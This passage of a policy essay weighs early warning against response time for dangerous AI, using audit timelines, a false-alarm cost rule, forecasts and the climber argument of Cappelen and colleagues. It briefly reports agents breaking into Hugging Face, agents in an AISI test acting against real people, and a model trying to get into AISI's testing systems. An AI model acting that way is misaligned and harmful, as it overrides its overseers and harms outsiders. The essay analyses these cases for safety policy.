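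The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic on this. OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack, and according to Jackson and Ford it accounted for 95% of the agents involved. When a company keeps a model in-house, there is one known place to switch it off, but the model may still reach other places, and fewer outsiders see the warning signs.

### Whether a response can be ready in time

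The notice can be compared with a real response time in Illinois. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to pass a law requiring annual independent audits of the largest AI developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the audits begin in 2028, which is about 18 months after the governor signed the law.

Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a leading company's model on the day a governor signs a similar law. If the lags measured by Epoch AI hold, open-weight models will have the same ability about 4 months later, and models that run on a gaming computer will have it after about 12. The audits would then begin

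18 − 12 = 6 months

after the ability reached home computers, and

18 − 4 = 14 months

after anyone could download it.

This calculation optimistically assumes that legislators had a finished bill ready to sign. If they needed six months to write and debate it, the audits would be 12 to 20 months late. A delay between seeing a sign and acting on it, like OpenAI's seven weeks, would add to that. The lag between open and closed models might also shrink. In cyber security, AISI measured it at 4 to 7 months this year, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

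The calculation is too pessimistic in other respects. It assumes that companies will keep releasing models with dangerous abilities, and that an ability is already dangerous when people first see it. If the first sign came a year before the dangerous version, the danger would reach open-weight models at 16 months and home computers at 24. Audits that began at 18 months would be only two months late for open-weight models and six months early for home computers. An extra year of notice largely determines whether a law works, and this is the best practical argument for funding early detection.

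The sum also applies to a law that somebody starts writing after the danger appears. The Illinois law, by contrast, will apply from its first audit to abilities that no one has yet thought of. Some responses are also faster than a law. In June the American government got two Anthropic models withdrawn in less than a day. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people outside their task, and it paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and resumed most of the paused tests around the start of October. In an earlier case, a model that faced an impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. A security alert went off and no damage followed.

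So the premise that responding takes longer than the warning allows is true of new laws, but not of powers, staff and procedures that already exist. Treaties take even longer than laws. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and it came into force in April 1997. An agreement between the United States and China on AI would similarly need ways for each side to check on the other. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that AI already helps enough with alignment research to make even a short pause useful. AI would be better after another year, but people could use that argument to justify waiting every year until it was too late. Coordinating a slowdown also takes a long time, so the work has to start well before then.

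#### The forecasts of November 2026

How urgent early warning is depends on when strong AI arrives. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward sharply in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development considerably. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at nearly every task before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that a minimal form of human-level general AI would arrive before 2028.

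If these forecasters are right, strong AI could well exist before the first auditor in Illinois starts work. But forecasts that move by years in a single update can also move back. The AI Futures Project also relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company. Kapoor and colleagues, who found that AI still does poorly at open-ended research, would expect AI to change the world more slowly, even if the models keep improving fast.

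The months before a model reaches home computers give no protection against a danger that starts inside a company. An internal model can do harm on the day it finishes training, or earlier, since the first message between OpenAI's agents appeared during a training run. Any response would need to be in place beforehand to be in time.

### What a false alarm costs

People can use a simple rule to decide when a warning deserves a response. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts, and *C* the cost of acting, which applies whether or not the danger is real. Assume for now that acting prevents the whole loss.

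| | Danger is real | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Act | *C* | *C* |
| Do nothing | *L* | 0 |

Acting always costs *C*. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose pausing the largest training runs for a few months would cost $20 billion, and the danger, if real, would cost $2 trillion. The pause would break even if the probability that the danger is real were 20 ÷ 2,000 = 1%. If the pause had an even chance of preventing the loss, that break-even probability would double to 2%.

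The rule allows many false alarms. At a probability of exactly 1%, people would pause a hundred times on average for each real danger, and those pauses would cost $2 trillion in total, as much as the loss they prevented. The premise that a false alarm costs less than a missed danger is true, but it doesn't justify acting on its own, because the number of false alarms for each real danger also matters.

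People can lower the threshold for acting by finding less disruptive precautions. Pausing one test for an hour disrupts OpenAI's work very little, so its 30-minute rule makes sense even if nearly every alert is false. A pause across the whole industry needs much better evidence. The threshold rule also leaves out the option of waiting for more information, which is often best when the loss is unlikely to happen in the meantime.

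#### GPT-2 and lost credibility

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages over nine months and published the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and sceptics have cited it ever since when a company calls a model dangerous.

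Lost credibility is a real cost, and it can go into the rule. Suppose that a false alarm makes people 10 percentage points less likely to heed a later warning, and that there is a 5% chance of a later danger as large as the one in the example. Each false alarm then costs a further

*K* = 0.10 × 0.05 × $2,000 billion = $10 billion

People pay this only if the alarm is false, so the condition for acting becomes

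*p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*L* + *K*) = 30 / 2,010 ≈ 1.5%

The threshold rises by half. That is a good reason to be careful about calling something an emergency, but not a reason to ignore warnings with a 5% or 10% chance of being right. The estimate of 10 percentage points is invented, and a society that had experienced several dramatic false alarms might ignore all later warnings.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has defended the way the company released GPT-2. According to Fortune (2025), he accused OpenAI of rewriting this history when it later described its approach to safety. He thought the new account favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He has a point about how to judge a precaution. Wearing a seat belt is not a mistake just because the driver does not crash, and nobody in early 2019 could be sure what people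 would do with a machine that wrote fluent text. OpenAI's delay was also temporary and had few downsides. The damage to credibility came largely from headlines that presented a cautious experiment as a confident prediction.

#### Who gains power

Early action gives power to whoever decides what counts as a warning sign. A government with authority to stop AI systems could use it against critics, and expensive safety rules could protect the largest companies from new competitors. Mills reports that some people think one solution is to keep the most advanced AI inside the top companies, which would leave only a few executives in possession of it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to such restrictions, partly because a single failure can do more damage when AI is concentrated in a few organisations.

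This objection is harder to answer than the one about credibility, because people can't easily take back power once they have granted it. Some remedies are familiar from other emergency powers, such as orders that expire unless a legislature renews them and courts that can overturn them. A remedy specific to AI is to give outside investigators a legal right of access, which would spread power and improve the evidence. Jackson and Ford complain that OpenAI itself chose who investigated the Hugging Face incident and what they could see. Doing nothing would leave power with the leading companies, which already control models that outsiders can't examine. Some resilience measures, such as preparing hospitals to work without computers, don't give anyone more power.

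#### Small chances of enormous losses

If *L* is the extinction of humanity, the rule can be used to justify almost anything. Counting all the people who might live over the next million years makes the loss so large that even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would justify stopping AI for good. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, so the answer would depend on a made-up probability.

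Thorstad questions whether the loss would be so enormous. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that preventing extinction this century does not secure the centuries that follow. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it will survive 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 more centuries on average. If people removed this century's risk completely, they would be sure of one century and could expect four more after it, a gain of one. With a risk of 1% per century, the expected number would rise from 99 to 100, again a gain of one. So preventing extinction now is worth astronomically more than this century only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. Some people expect this because they think humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, but Thorstad finds the evidence for it weak.

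Thorstad's result is a good answer to people who rely on the distant future. But most of the case for early warning still stands, because a century includes the lives of everyone now alive, and their deaths would be a large enough loss for the rule. Carlsmith's probability estimate of 5% to 10% is well above the threshold in the example, while Thorstad's, far below 0.01%, is well under it. The rule doesn't help determine which estimate is right.

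#### Whether delaying a failure makes it worse

A stranger objection is that safety measures may increase the danger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue this in *AI Safety*, though they accept that AI threatens humanity. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it is kinder to refuse and let her fall now and break an ankle.

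Their argument about AI has the same structure. A serious failure, by which they mean an event that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen eventually. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. So people who expect safety measures to make things worse should not take them.

Suppose that without a certain measure AI would fail soon and kill 20,000 people, and that with the measure any failure would come later and kill 2 million. The measure reduces expected deaths only if it has more than a 99% chance of preventing the failure altogether.

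Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. Optimists say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Others would limit the harm when safety fails, for instance with the defences that advocates of resilience recommend. A third group says that we should look beyond a single failure, because people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people somewhere, that near-perfect protection is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even if protection keeps pace with danger on average, a brief lapse will be catastrophic once AI is powerful enough. They answer the third group that the same reasoning applies each time AI grows more powerful after a failure.

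The argument is good against one kind of safety work, in which a company patches each fault just well enough to continue and then trains a stronger model. Training a model on cases that resemble a test is a clear example, because it makes a fault harder to see without removing it. OpenAI's response to Hugging Face might be another, if the new monitoring only lets the company go on to a model that can defeat it.

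But a pause, unlike chalk, keeps the climber at her present height. If people stop or slow AI when they see a warning sign, its power at the first failure does not rise, and the premise about postponement no longer applies. Cappelen and colleagues mention that bans on some research and restrictions on hardware might follow from their view. Their argument also depends mostly on their certainty about failure, which they support less well than the rest. And because they count only disasters that kill thousands, they leave out the small failures that early warning depends on. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, but it led OpenAI to hold back its largest training run.
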